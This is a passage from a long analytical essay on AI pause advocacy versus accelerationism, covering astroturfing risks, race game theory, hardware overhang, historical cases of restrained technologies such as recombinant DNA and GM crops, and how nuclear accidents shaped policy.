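This answers Landau-Taylor only in part. "Nobody may build this" is a less inviting message than "whoever builds this will be immensely powerful", but the first implies the second, and a government could pursue the power and ignore the warning, as the companies' founders did. Still, the episode is the closest thing to a test of what happens when people who fear AI help to speed it up. Landau-Taylor says leading figures in the movement now regret their part in launching the companies.

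### What a hidden aim would cost

The early advocates at least said what they believed, which a pause group that lobbied for speed could not do. Nobody has measured how the public would react if it found out about such a group. The closest research is on astroturfing, in which a company or lobbyist pays for a group that poses as a grassroots movement. Lock and Seele gave people descriptions of astroturf groups. Participants considered the groups barely trustworthy or authentic, and even less so when they thought astroturfing was common.

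Exposing a deceptive group can also reduce trust in honest ones. In two survey experiments in *Poisoning the Well*, participants learned that a local advocacy group was a front, for a corporation in one experiment and for a think tank in the other. Their trust in advocacy groups in general fell. If the same applies here, exposing one deceptive pause group would hurt every organisation that had campaigned honestly for a pause. A survey can't show how long the distrust would last.

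Concealment can also alienate allies. In March 2026 the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child-safety organisations to support its policy proposals. Its emails and website did not mention OpenAI, its biggest funder, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. *OpenAI caught funding child AI group without disclosure* reports that at least two members left when they found out, and quotes a nonprofit leader who called it "a very grimy feeling". OpenAI had concealed only its funding. It did want the bill the coalition was promoting, which it had drawn up with the advocacy group Common Sense Media. A pause group that had switched would be concealing its purpose, which would give its allies more reason to feel used.

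Recruitment would be harder still. People join PauseAI because they want a pause. If the leaders told them about the switch, hundreds of volunteers would have to keep the secret. If the leaders didn't, the group would attract people who wanted faster AI and would be no help after an accident. When Petillo hands out flyers, the most suspicious passers-by are those who think he is *in favour* of AI. Elmore sees a similar problem with people who fear AI but work for the companies that make it. Outsiders struggle to believe that anyone would help build a technology they consider deadly, so they suspect a ploy.

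Suspicion of the movement is already widespread. In *INVESTIGATION*, a Stanford Review article, Wang (2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a slowdown through a network of political committees, charities and research groups. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) describes claims that people who warn about AI are part of a paid campaign to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, and finds that industry insiders are helping to spread them. Williams (2026) criticizes the movement from the opposite side, accusing it in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* of being too close to AI companies.

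A group that campaigns openly for its own goal can still be called a fraud, but if it is honest, it can publish its demands and donors and invite people to check. If the group had switched tactics, the accusation would be true.

### Why accelerationists refuse guardrails

Accelerationists could ask for guardrails openly, but most refuse, largely because of how they expect rules to behave once they exist.

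They expect rules to stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. They can point to PauseAI's proposed limit at the level of GPT-4, which everyday products passed long ago. They also expect one rule to lead to another. Discussing Yudkowsky's proposal for a worldwide ban, Landau-Taylor argues that better algorithms would keep lowering the amount of computing power that a private person could safely own. Inspectors would then ask for more surveillance powers and get them, and would eventually seize computers that had once been legal. A duty to publish safety reports is far less intrusive, but any cap on computing power would come under the same pressure to tighten.

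Pause advocates have given accelerationists some grounds for suspicion. In her 2023 case for a pause, Elmore pointed out that American environmental law only requires builders to list the possible effects of certain projects, yet federal agencies take 3.4 years on average to do it. She offered this as a reason to adopt similar rules for AI. An accelerationist who reads it could reasonably conclude that modest paperwork requirements are a first step toward a halt.

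The third complaint is that rules favour incumbents. A $10 million safety audit would be a minor expense for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but would bankrupt a start-up with $5 million in the bank. *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) argues that any law strong enough to reduce the risk of extinction would also cut the big companies' profits, and calls a bill that Anthropic circulated this year "milquetoast". If that is right, the complaint is strongest against mild rules that large companies readily accept. Under the switching argument, accelerationists should support roughly those rules, so the complaint counts against switching.

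Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks that too much AI regulation would do very little harm compared with too little. She adds that if AI is as good as its supporters say, people are unlikely to forget about it during a pause. This argument will persuade readers who share her view of the danger, but accelerationists who think that each year of delay causes deaths will weigh the harms differently.

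### Objections from people who also fear AI

Some of the most determined critics of pause campaigns want AI to slow down. One of their worries is that a campaign that uses up politicians' limited time and goodwill on a hopeless demand today may find none left when a pause becomes possible. The usual reply is that political strength grows with use. Both can be true, depending on who is campaigning. A legislator who has made colleagues vote on a doomed bill may not get a second chance, while a mass movement can gain members even by losing the same vote.

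Events in 2026 offer some support for the optimists. Less than three weeks before the midterm elections, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future, the pro-AI super PAC, had received no new donations in the previous quarter, while committees that favour AI safety had become a major source of money. Public campaigning had evidently not exhausted politicians' or donors' interest in the subject, though support for AI safety is much broader than support for a pause.

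Visibility has also brought political attacks. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes how the Trump administration attacked effective altruists for promoting AI "doom". Elmore called politicisation the biggest danger of her own strategy. Her nightmare in 2023 was that Trump would adopt the slogan "Pause AI" and drive his opponents towards accelerationism. Garrison Lovely (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, disagrees, arguing that partisan support doesn't spoil an issue that is already popular. When Bernie Sanders came out against Flock surveillance cameras, many right-wingers said they disliked him but agreed. Lovely's examples are hand-picked, and he concedes that it would be bad if the right became more hostile to AI safety.

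Another objection is that if pause advocates predict a catastrophe and it doesn't come, people may ignore the next warning, even if it is correct. The risk is greater when campaigners name a year, because they can be proved wrong when it ends. A demand to stop until someone has shown that the systems are safe has no such deadline. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 British and American participants, in which warnings about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about AI's immediate harms. The results suggest that these warnings don't distract people from immediate harms, but they don't settle whether people would tire of hearing the warnings for ten years.

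The same essay argues that campaigners should lead with something other than extinction when they address the public, even though frank talk of it helped the campaign group ControlAI win over more than a hundred British parliamentarians. In Petillo's experience with flyers, between a quarter and a half of the people he talks to are open to the idea of extinction, and most of the rest pay more attention to unemployment, deepfakes or military uses. A group can talk about those first without deceiving anyone, as long as it is open about its demand. But the allies it gains may settle for less. A union that wants a pause to protect jobs, for example, might accept job guarantees instead.

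The newest objection comes from Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger who supports a global pause. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) attacks "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", a strategy that calls for companies that take the danger seriously to stop at once and for their employees to quit, whatever their rivals do. He objects that companies that have already stopped can't carry out his backup plan. If no treaty comes, he wants the more careful companies to be in the lead and to spend that lead, perhaps six months, on safety research with almost superintelligent systems.

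Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty has a 10% chance of being adopted and would always prevent catastrophe, and that without one the backup plan has a 20% chance of working. The overall chance of safety is then 28%. If the careful companies stopping now halved the backup plan's chance to 10%, the treaty's chance would have to double to 20% to keep the overall chance at 28%.

Alexander's objection applies to Elmore's view that it is wrong to work for AI companies, but not to the demand for a treaty. Writing to legislators doesn't undermine the backup plan, and it draws few people away from research because campaigning requires different skills. Petillo did try technical work first, but he came to think that volunteers were pursuing the best ideas while the major funding went into getting AI systems to align themselves, and that only governments could change those incentives. He reports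 little hostility on the street and says the strongest pushback comes from people who think social change is impossible.

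## The argument that campaigns cannot change the speed of AI

Some serious thinkers agree with the passers-by who tell Petillo that nobody can change anything. If profit and rivalry set the pace of AI, both camps are wasting their time, whether they press for their own demand or their opponents'.

### The case for inevitability

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, make the boldest version of this argument. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor.

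People who argue that campaigns cannot change the speed of AI point out that inventors often make the same discovery at the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that smelters still use to make aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Kelly (2010) describes how the psychologist Dean Simonton mapped this pattern across 1,546 inventions. If somebody will make an invention as soon as it becomes possible, a campaigner who talks one inventor out of it only changes who makes it. Barnett and colleagues think AI fits this pattern. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

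Their other argument is about incentives. Nuclear power stalled in the United States, but they don't count that as proof that a technology can be controlled, because coal and gas do the same job for about the same price. They think nuclear weapons are a better test. Nothing else could do what those weapons did, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop them from spreading. The American government's attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. They accept that human cloning looks like an exception, but point out that a country that cloned people would wait decades for any advantage. AI could soon raise output in almost every industry, so a country that refused it would fall behind.

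Simultaneous discovery shows that individual inventors are replaceable, but not that a whole profession, a government, or two governments acting together would be powerless. The catalogues also contain only things that somebody invented, and technologies that people decided against leave little for historians to count. Even useful discoveries can go undeveloped for years. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, notes that Alexander Fleming saw mould killing bacteria in 1928 and that nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. Nuclear weapons are a mixed example too, since only nine countries have them and many more could.

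A bigger problem is that Barnett and colleagues deny only that people can give up a technology for good. They accept that people can delay it or regulate its use, and most pause advocates are asking for a delay. The essay also ends with a job advertisement for people who want to help "accelerate the inevitable", which implies that people can change how fast AI is developed.

Other critics also dispute that the destination is fixed. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* objects that this kind of determinism rules out any change in how well humanity acts as a group, even though the long-run trend has been towards more coordination. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, thinks people can at least choose to develop some kinds of technology faster than others. Both replies depend on coordination, and those who expect coordination on AI to fail usually cite rivalry.

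### The race as a game

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter from AI company staff, says every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic had similarly argued in June that a pause by a single lab would do little except change who leads the field.

Grace turns this into a simple game. Two countries, A and B, each have ten units of wealth, and each decides whether to build a powerful AI. Building costs one unit. If only one country builds, it takes everything the other has. But if anyone builds, there is also a chance *p* that the AI destroys both countries and all their wealth. Country A can then expect these gains or losses:

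- 0 if neither builds;
- 9 − 20*p* if only A builds;
- −1 − 10*p* if both build;
- −10 if only B builds.

Grace works out the case where *p* is 50%. The other rows here use her payoffs with different odds.

| Chance that building destroys everyone | Neither builds | Only A builds | Both build | Only B builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 5 | −3 | −10 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −6 | −10 |
| 95% | 0 | −10 | −10.5 | −10 |

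At 20%, A does better by building, whether or not B builds. B reasons the same way, so both build and both end up worse off than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is what most people mean by an arms race. At 50%, A does best by doing the same as B. If B holds back, A loses a unit on average by building, but if B builds, A loses less by building than by holding back. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. At 95%, A does better by holding back even if B builds. With these payoffs, the first game changes to the second at 45%, and the second to the third at 90%.

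Grace invented the payoffs, so the thresholds aren't estimates, but they do show that the existence of a rival isn't enough to make racing sensible. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, makes the same point with different numbers in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if your country rushes and wins, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose also that a world your country leads is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and a world that neither leads is worth the average of a world you lead and a world the rival leads. Rushing while the rival waits is then worth 0.5. Waiting together is worth more than that if a world led by the rival is worth at least 0.12. So a country should wait if its rival waits, unless it thinks living under the rival would be almost as bad as extinction. Some people in Washington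 probably do think that about China, or talk as if they do.

Both models leave out the possibility that AI could make everyone richer, which matters a great deal to accelerationists. Suppose each builder that survives gets five extra units, and both governments put the risk at 2%. If both build, each can then expect to gain 3.7 units, so neither would sign a treaty to stop, even one that worked perfectly. Carlsmith also warns that a government that doesn't believe in the danger won't want a deal.

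The fatalist position is weakest on governments' beliefs about danger. Campaigners can change how dangerous governments believe AI to be, even though they can't change the danger itself, and in these games that belief decides whether a country builds AI. If governments were alarmed enough, they wouldn't even need a treaty to hold back. Grace points out that the world avoids eating sand without any enforcement, because nearly everyone can see it's a bad idea.

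#### What an enforceable agreement would change

At more moderate levels of alarm, belief isn't enough. In the 20% row, both countries would like a deal, and each gains five units by secretly breaking it. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q* and shut the project down, so that the cheat loses the one unit already spent. Cheating is then worth 5(1 − *q*) − *q*, which falls below zero only when *q* exceeds about 83%, a demanding standard. If the other parties also punish a cheat, for example by cutting off trade, a lower detection rate can be enough. With a 50% chance of detection, a penalty of more than four units makes cheating a losing bet.

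Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten China's trade to get a deal that binds both sides. Such a threat changes the payoffs, but it could easily start a trade war.

An agreement among companies would be simpler to enforce, because governments can already fine them. But Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law, which stops competitors from colluding, might forbid companies from making the agreement themselves.

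Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for slower development and Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, it would prove they only wanted rules that favoured them. That test is unfair in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still lose by going first. Amodei had already written that if democracies alone slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

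He also suggested ways to make the deal easier. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists them in order of difficulty, from a ban on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, to shared testing before release, to a "speed limit" on AI systems that build improved versions of themselves. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent. The game gives this approach some support, because if secretly exceeding a speed limit gained a country two units instead of five, inspectors would need to catch only two in three cheats. The same article names competition, profit and Trump's opposition as obstacles to all of these options.

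### Whether slowing AI would do harm

Some opponents of a pause think one could happen but would make things worse. *AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023), a reply to the open letter of March 2023, is the best-known case for this view. Belrose expected a pause to cover only some countries, to cover software but not chips, and to end abruptly.

She argued that if only some countries paused, careless researchers would move to the others or rent computers there, and governments outside the pause would use the time to catch up. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the 2023 debate, adds that the companies most worried about safety would also be the most likely to obey a pause. People now make the argument about relocation for data centres too. Depp (2026), in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, says that when a government bans one, "the facility simply goes elsewhere".

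This is a good argument against stopping in one country and hoping for the best. Pause advocates answer that a national pause could be a stopgap until there is a treaty. Belrose replies that calling it a stopgap doesn't make a treaty more likely, and that advocates have to say what happens if there never is one.

Even then, speeding up isn't always the best response to a rival who won't stop. In a more detailed model, Grace lets each player divide its effort between speed and safety, and assumes that half the benefit of one side's safety work reaches the other. She gives unsafe AI only a 7% chance of causing doom, plus a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, and has the rival put everything into speed. The first player still does best by spending all its effort on safety, because making a reckless winner half as reckless is worth more than a chance of winning. Grace doesn't trust the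 model much, but uses it to show that being in a race isn't enough to determine whether a player should speed up.

Belrose's argument about chips is known as the hardware overhang. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power that a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. If a pause stopped training but let chipmakers continue at that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Developers would use all of this extra computing power as soon as the pause ended, and AI would improve suddenly, leaving less time to notice and correct mistakes.

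The size of the jump depends heavily on the length of the pause. By her figures, after the six months that the open letter requested, a dollar would have bought only about 15% more computing power. After two years, it would buy 1.7 times as much. Algorithms would also keep improving. Carlsmith cites an estimate that every eight months, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance. At that rate, two years of uninterrupted research would contribute a factor of eight, and the combined jump would be about fourteenfold. But he expects research to slow in a pause, partly because experiments need computing power too. *We're not ready* adds that if people decide pause advocates "cried wolf", the race afterwards could be more intense than the one before.

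All of that progress would have happened without a pause, but earlier and more evenly. The harm comes from the sudden jump, so a government could avoid most of it by also limiting chips or by lifting the restrictions in stages. Belrose doubted that politicians would be that careful. Carlsmith prefers rules that require developers to meet a safety standard before each increase in capability, so that the restrictions never lift all at once.

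The past three years have been a rough test of her claim about safety research. She argued that researchers confined to models no stronger than GPT-4 would learn little, since they could already make GPT-4 behave fairly well, and that the field had spent its earlier years on unproductive theories. There was no pause, so researchers have had much stronger models to study. Yet the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* still see a real risk that AI will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Safety research may have improved as much as she hoped and still fallen behind. Her objection also applies only to a pause that stops safety researchers from using strong models, and Carlsmith would let that work continue.

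Finally, Belrose worries that a global ban would need a global authority strong enough to become a tyranny. Carlsmith takes this seriously because there is no neutral body that both the United States and China would trust with their secrets, so whoever enforced the ban might also gain control of the technology.

Carlsmith is less troubled by the accelerationists' complaint that people die while they wait. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. If safe superintelligence would end all those deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile for people living today only if it cuts the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. He thinks the first few years of delay would easily do that but later ones might not. If future generations count too, the required cut falls to about a tenth of a point, by his figures.

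The argument that a pause would do harm and the argument that nothing can slow AI do not support each other, though people often present them together as if they did. A pause can push research abroad or cause a jump in capability only if it first changes the course of development somewhere. Belrose keeps the two arguments separate. She thinks a global pause is very unlikely, and that it would be bad if campaigners did get one. Anyone who agrees that a pause would be bad has a strong reason to care what campaigners do.

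### Four technologies that people held back

Grace answers fatalism by arguing that people hold back valuable technologies all the time, including geoengineering, recreational drugs and a good deal of medicine. For instance, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. AI Impacts, the research group where she published the essay, later collected more cases of what it calls resisted technological temptations. Grace gives most of her examples only a line, and they look different when one considers who held the technology back.

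In July 1974 a committee of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, made by splicing genes from one organism into another. They feared creating bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from cancer viruses. The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the danger. American guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment from 1976, and officials began to relax them within three years. The researchers started the halt themselves, and local campaigners got involved later. Cost had little to do with the halt, since nobody had a product to sell yet. By 1978 the start-up Genentech and its partners had bacteria making human insulin.

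The American supersonic airliner project ended in March 1971, when Congress stopped funding Boeing's prototype. The physicist William Shurcliff had campaigned against the noise for four years through his Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, and environmental groups had joined him. They deserve a good share of the credit, but the project was already vulnerable because it needed public money. The aircraft made poor commercial sense, as Britain and France found when they built Concorde and sold it only to their own national airlines. The noise also led the government to ban civilian supersonic flight over American land in 1973, and Trump did not order the ban's repeal until June 2025. Campaigners won the vote in Congress, but cost explains why no company then built the plane with its own money.

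Campaigners' clearest win was against genetically modified crops in Europe. American farmers were already buying the seeds in large quantities when Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and others turned European shoppers against them. The recent scandal over "mad cow" disease helped the campaign, because it had left people distrustful of official assurances about food. Supermarkets removed the modified ingredients. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and in 2015 it let member states ban cultivation, which most of them did. European farmers still grow only one such crop commercially, a type of maize, mostly in Spain. Europe has therefore restrained the technology for more than a quarter of a century against the wishes of a profitable industry. But this is also a good example of displacement, because the crops spread across the Americas, Europe imports them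 as animal feed, and in 2012 the German company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina.

Editing the genes of human embryos, so that children inherit the changes, became practical after CRISPR was invented in 2012. Dozens of countries forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, some under laws older than CRISPR, and since 2015 Congress has barred American regulators from considering a trial. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. His colleagues condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Scientists, ethicists and legislators achieved most of this restraint without a mass movement. It helped that the technique can make unintended changes, and that most couples who want to avoid passing on a disease can have their embryos screened instead. The restraint has lasted over a decade,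 but it may be weakening. In 2025 Preventive, an American start-up, said it had raised nearly $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

Restraint worked for a time in all these cases, so they don't show how often it fails. Barnett and colleagues could also accept all four, because none of these technologies offered a quick and overwhelming advantage to whoever built it. The cases do disprove the broader claim that campaigners never affect the speed of a technology, since campaigners clearly slowed the crops in Europe and helped slow the airliner.

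### What made restraint easier

Restraint was easier when few people could build a technology, when they gave up little money by not building it, and when others would notice if they built it.

| Technology | Who could build it | Profit given up | How easily others could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small community of researchers, mostly on public grants | Little at the time | Hard to inspect, but researchers knew each other's work |
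| Supersonic airliner | A few government-funded programmes | None without a subsidy | Impossible to hide |
| Modified crops in Europe | A few large seed companies | Substantial, though ordinary seed was available | Easy, with a test of the plant |
| Edited embryos | Specialists with access to a fertility clinic | Small so far | Hard before a birth |
| Advanced AI | A handful of leading companies that depend on very few chip suppliers | Very large | Easy for big data centres, hard for research on algorithms |

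AI clearly has the first feature, at least for now. Carlsmith stresses that the supply of advanced chips depends heavily on two companies, ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan, which uses them to make the chips. An agreement that included both companies would give governments more control over AI than anyone has had over embryo editing.

AI lacks the second. Anthropic and OpenAI had both been heading for share sales that ABC News described as potentially record-breaking when their leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026. OpenAI postponed its sale, and Altman gave safety work as a reason, so profit isn't the only factor. But nobody in the four cases had to give up that much money, and European farmers who went without genetically modified maize could plant ordinary maize.

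The two sides have the most to argue about on detecting violations of a pause. A data centre large enough to train a leading model uses a lot of power and is hard to hide. Research on better algorithms needs far less power, and monitoring all of it would require surveillance powers that Carlsmith finds frightening in themselves. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing a treaty banning such weapons, because the treaty had no effective inspections. If algorithms kept improving at the recent rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith therefore doubts that governments could sustain a pause for decades. He thinks a large coalition that controlled the chips could manage at least a few years, and that those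 years would be the most useful for safety research.

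## Whether disasters turn the public and governments against a technology

The argument for switching tactics depends on the historical claim that when a technology fails in public, people turn against it and governments hold it back for decades. *PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides* uses nuclear power as its example and blames three accidents for the industry's stagnation. That explanation fits Germany fairly well but not the United States, where utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the first of those accidents.

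### Three Mile Island

American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, though many people still date the end of American reactor building to it. Part of a reactor core melted there on 28 March 1979. Nobody died, but the accident frightened the country. Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*, written soon afterwards, gives 41 orders in 1973, two in 1978 and none in 1979. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) reports that utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, so the reactors finished from that era had all been ordered at least five years before the accident.

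Visualizing Energy's *Watch the history of nuclear power in the U.S.* counts more than 120 reactors that American utilities cancelled. About 40% of the cancellations, or roughly fifty, came before 1979, so the Three Mile Island accident that year could not have caused them. Fear could have caused the rest, but utilities had many other reasons to cancel. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, but after the oil shocks it grew by only about 3%. Utilities like to have 15–20% more capacity than they need at peak times. By 1975 they had 35% more, and they were still building. Interest rates then reached about 20% around 1980, which was especially damaging for plants that took a decade to build and earned nothing until they opened. Some builders had made things worse by starting work with only a tenth of the design complete.

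The Three Mile Island accident probably harmed the nuclear industry mostly through regulation. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Double Symbolism of the Three Mile Island Restart* blames a wave of new federal rules for soaring costs at half-built plants and for the long gap in construction that followed. Koomey and Hultman agree that the rules raised costs and caused delays, but they doubt that utilities would have ordered new reactors without the accident. They also note that costs climbed in France, Germany and Britain, which had no similar accident. They admit that nobody will ever know exactly how much each cause contributed. Their case about new orders is hard to rebut, but the Breakthrough Institute's account is more persuasive for the plants already under construction.

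Cost and fear are also harder to separate than this argument implies. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with pro-environmental politics, while coal plants did not. Environmentalists at the time opposed nuclear power and often tolerated coal. If local opposition made reactors more expensive, their high cost was partly a result of politics. The evidence is only suggestive, and even if it is right, it gives little support to the switching argument, because the opponents campaigned openly for what they wanted and many had started years before Three Mile Island.

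Koomey and Hultman note that the industry had assured Americans such an accident couldn't happen, so when it did, people stopped believing the industry about other things too. Several leaders of AI companies, by contrast, have said publicly that their products might kill everyone. An AI accident wouldn't break the same kind of promise, though it might make their warnings seem less abstract.

### Chernobyl and the rivals of nuclear power

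The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 was far worse, and there is better evidence that it slowed the growth of nuclear power. Soon afterwards, the share of people in Finland with a positive view of nuclear energy fell from 35% to 22%, and the share with a negative view rose from 32% to 44%. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) cite those polls in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary study of how the accident affected reactor building worldwide.

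They compare how fast the number of working reactors grew before and after the accident in each of the 34 countries that have ever built a nuclear plant. The average country added between 0.3 and 0.7 fewer reactors a year afterwards, depending on whether the calculation adjusts for national income or for each country's existing trend. In the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, the drop was between 0.7 and 1.2 reactors a year. In the other 19 it was about 0.3 at most, and one of the three calculations shows no drop.

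A serious weakness of these figures is that they count reactors in operation rather than reactors ordered. By 1979 an American plant took about twelve years to build. American utilities never finished a reactor ordered after 1973, so the last ones would have been due around 1985, and the American total was bound to level off in the late 1980s with or without Chernobyl. The United States had 90 of the 294 reactors in democracies. France had the next largest number and already got about 70% of its electricity from them, so it had little need for many more. Some of the sudden drop in 1986 therefore reflects decisions made in the 1970s. The accident could still have delayed plants that were nearly finished, and *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023) attributes the slowdown in democracies to longer construction delays.

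The study is more convincing on who made use of the accident. In Britain, mining unions sponsored some Labour members of parliament. The miners had lost a bitter year-long strike in 1985 against a government that wanted nuclear power partly to depend less on them. After Chernobyl, each member they sponsored gave about one and a half more anti-nuclear speeches a year than before, relative to other members. The average was one every four years. Members sponsored by other unions showed no such change, and the miners' members did not talk more about hospitals or clean water, so general concern for public safety is an unlikely explanation.

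In the United States, Makarin and colleagues followed 381 fossil fuel companies. The chance that a company gave money to a candidate rose by about four percentage points in the election cycle of the Chernobyl accident, from an average of about 20% across all the companies in the data. Members of Congress who received more of this money were more hostile to nuclear power after Chernobyl, though not before, and the effect was concentrated in close votes. Newspapers that carried a lot of fossil fuel advertising also printed more anti-nuclear articles than others, though the companies had not bought extra advertisements. Donations rose much more after Fukushima, but American oil and gas companies had other reasons to spend in 2012, including a fight over climate policy.

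If this is right, public fear gave an opportunity to a wealthy industry that sold a substitute for nuclear power. AI has many critics, but it is hard to think of an industry as rich as oil and coal that would sell more if AI companies sold less. The mining unions may be a closer parallel. They were losing members and influence, nuclear power threatened their jobs, and they already had people in parliament when the accident happened.

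### Fukushima and the return to nuclear power

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Governments were reacting to the same accident at the same time, so the differences between their responses are a good guide to how much those responses depend on local politics.

Germany reacted most strongly, though it was some 9,000 kilometres away. Only months earlier, Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors. Within days of the accident it ordered the oldest to shut down, and by the summer parliament had voted to close all of them by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, slightly delayed by the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Germany had had a mass anti-nuclear movement since the 1970s and a Green party that grew out of it, and an earlier government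 had passed a phase-out law in 2002, which Merkel had just weakened. The accident let the movement win back what it had recently lost. Makarin and colleagues cite an estimate that replacing the closed plants with fossil fuels did three to eight billion euros of harm a year, mainly through air pollution.

Japan had far more reason to abandon nuclear power. Its 54 reactors had supplied about a quarter of its electricity, and by 2013 all of them were idle. The government had announced in 2012 that it wanted to end nuclear power by the 2030s, but that December voters replaced it with a party that dropped the plan. Restarting the reactors was slow because operators had to meet stricter standards, win over local governments and fight lawsuits. By the end of 2025 they had restarted 14. The accident deprived Japan of most of its nuclear power for over a decade, but it did not lead to a lasting decision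 to abandon it.

Italians voted against new nuclear plants in a referendum three months after the Fukushima accident. China stopped approving new plants for about a year and a half and then built more than any other country. American regulators licensed two new reactors in Georgia less than a year after the accident. *The Nuclear Renaissance* (2020) describes continuing opposition in many wealthy Western countries while more than sixty reactors were under construction worldwide.

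Ukraine continued to rely on nuclear power after the Chernobyl disaster. Its parliament banned new reactors in 1990 but lifted the ban three years later, when the country was short of energy. Chernobyl's surviving reactors kept producing power until 2000. Nuclear plants came to supply more than half of Ukraine's electricity, according to a Kennan Institute blog. Countries closer to Chernobyl seem less affected by its memory, according to the same blog. Those countries also tended to have fewer alternatives to nuclear power.

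American opinion also recovered. Gallup found that 62% of Americans favoured nuclear energy in 2010, 44% in 2016 and 61% in 2025. Makarin and colleagues attribute the fall to Fukushima, but Gallup measured support at 57% both just before the accident and a year later. Most of the decline came after that, when fuel was cheap, so the accident is a doubtful explanation for it.

Money also mattered at Three Mile Island. The plant's undamaged reactor restarted in 1985 and ran for 34 years beside the wrecked one. Its owner closed it in 2019 because cheap gas had made it unprofitable. In 2024 the company announced that it would reopen the reactor to sell electricity to Microsoft, whose data centres need it partly for AI. Accelerationists can take some comfort from that, although forty years is still a long delay for a technology.

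### Why some disasters change the law

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden event that draws attention to a problem. John Kingdon introduced the term in 1984 as part of a theory about how governments decide what to work on. He described three separate streams: problems that compete for attention, policies that experts and campaigners have already worked out, and politics, such as who holds office and what the public seems to want. A law becomes possible when the three come together, usually for a short time. A disaster can draw attention to a problem, but passing a law still requires a policy that is ready and enough political support.

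Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, tested this idea on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His best example of a disaster that changed the law is the *Exxon Valdez* spill, which released 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spill legislation for 14 years, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the spill. Three Mile Island had less concrete results, which Birkland attributes to its less visible damage and an already polarised debate over nuclear power.

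He calls such disasters "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which of them will matter. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, set out his definition. The event must:

- happen suddenly and be fairly rare;
- do harm, or reveal that greater harm is possible;
- affect a particular place or group of people;
- become known to the public and to policymakers at almost the same time.

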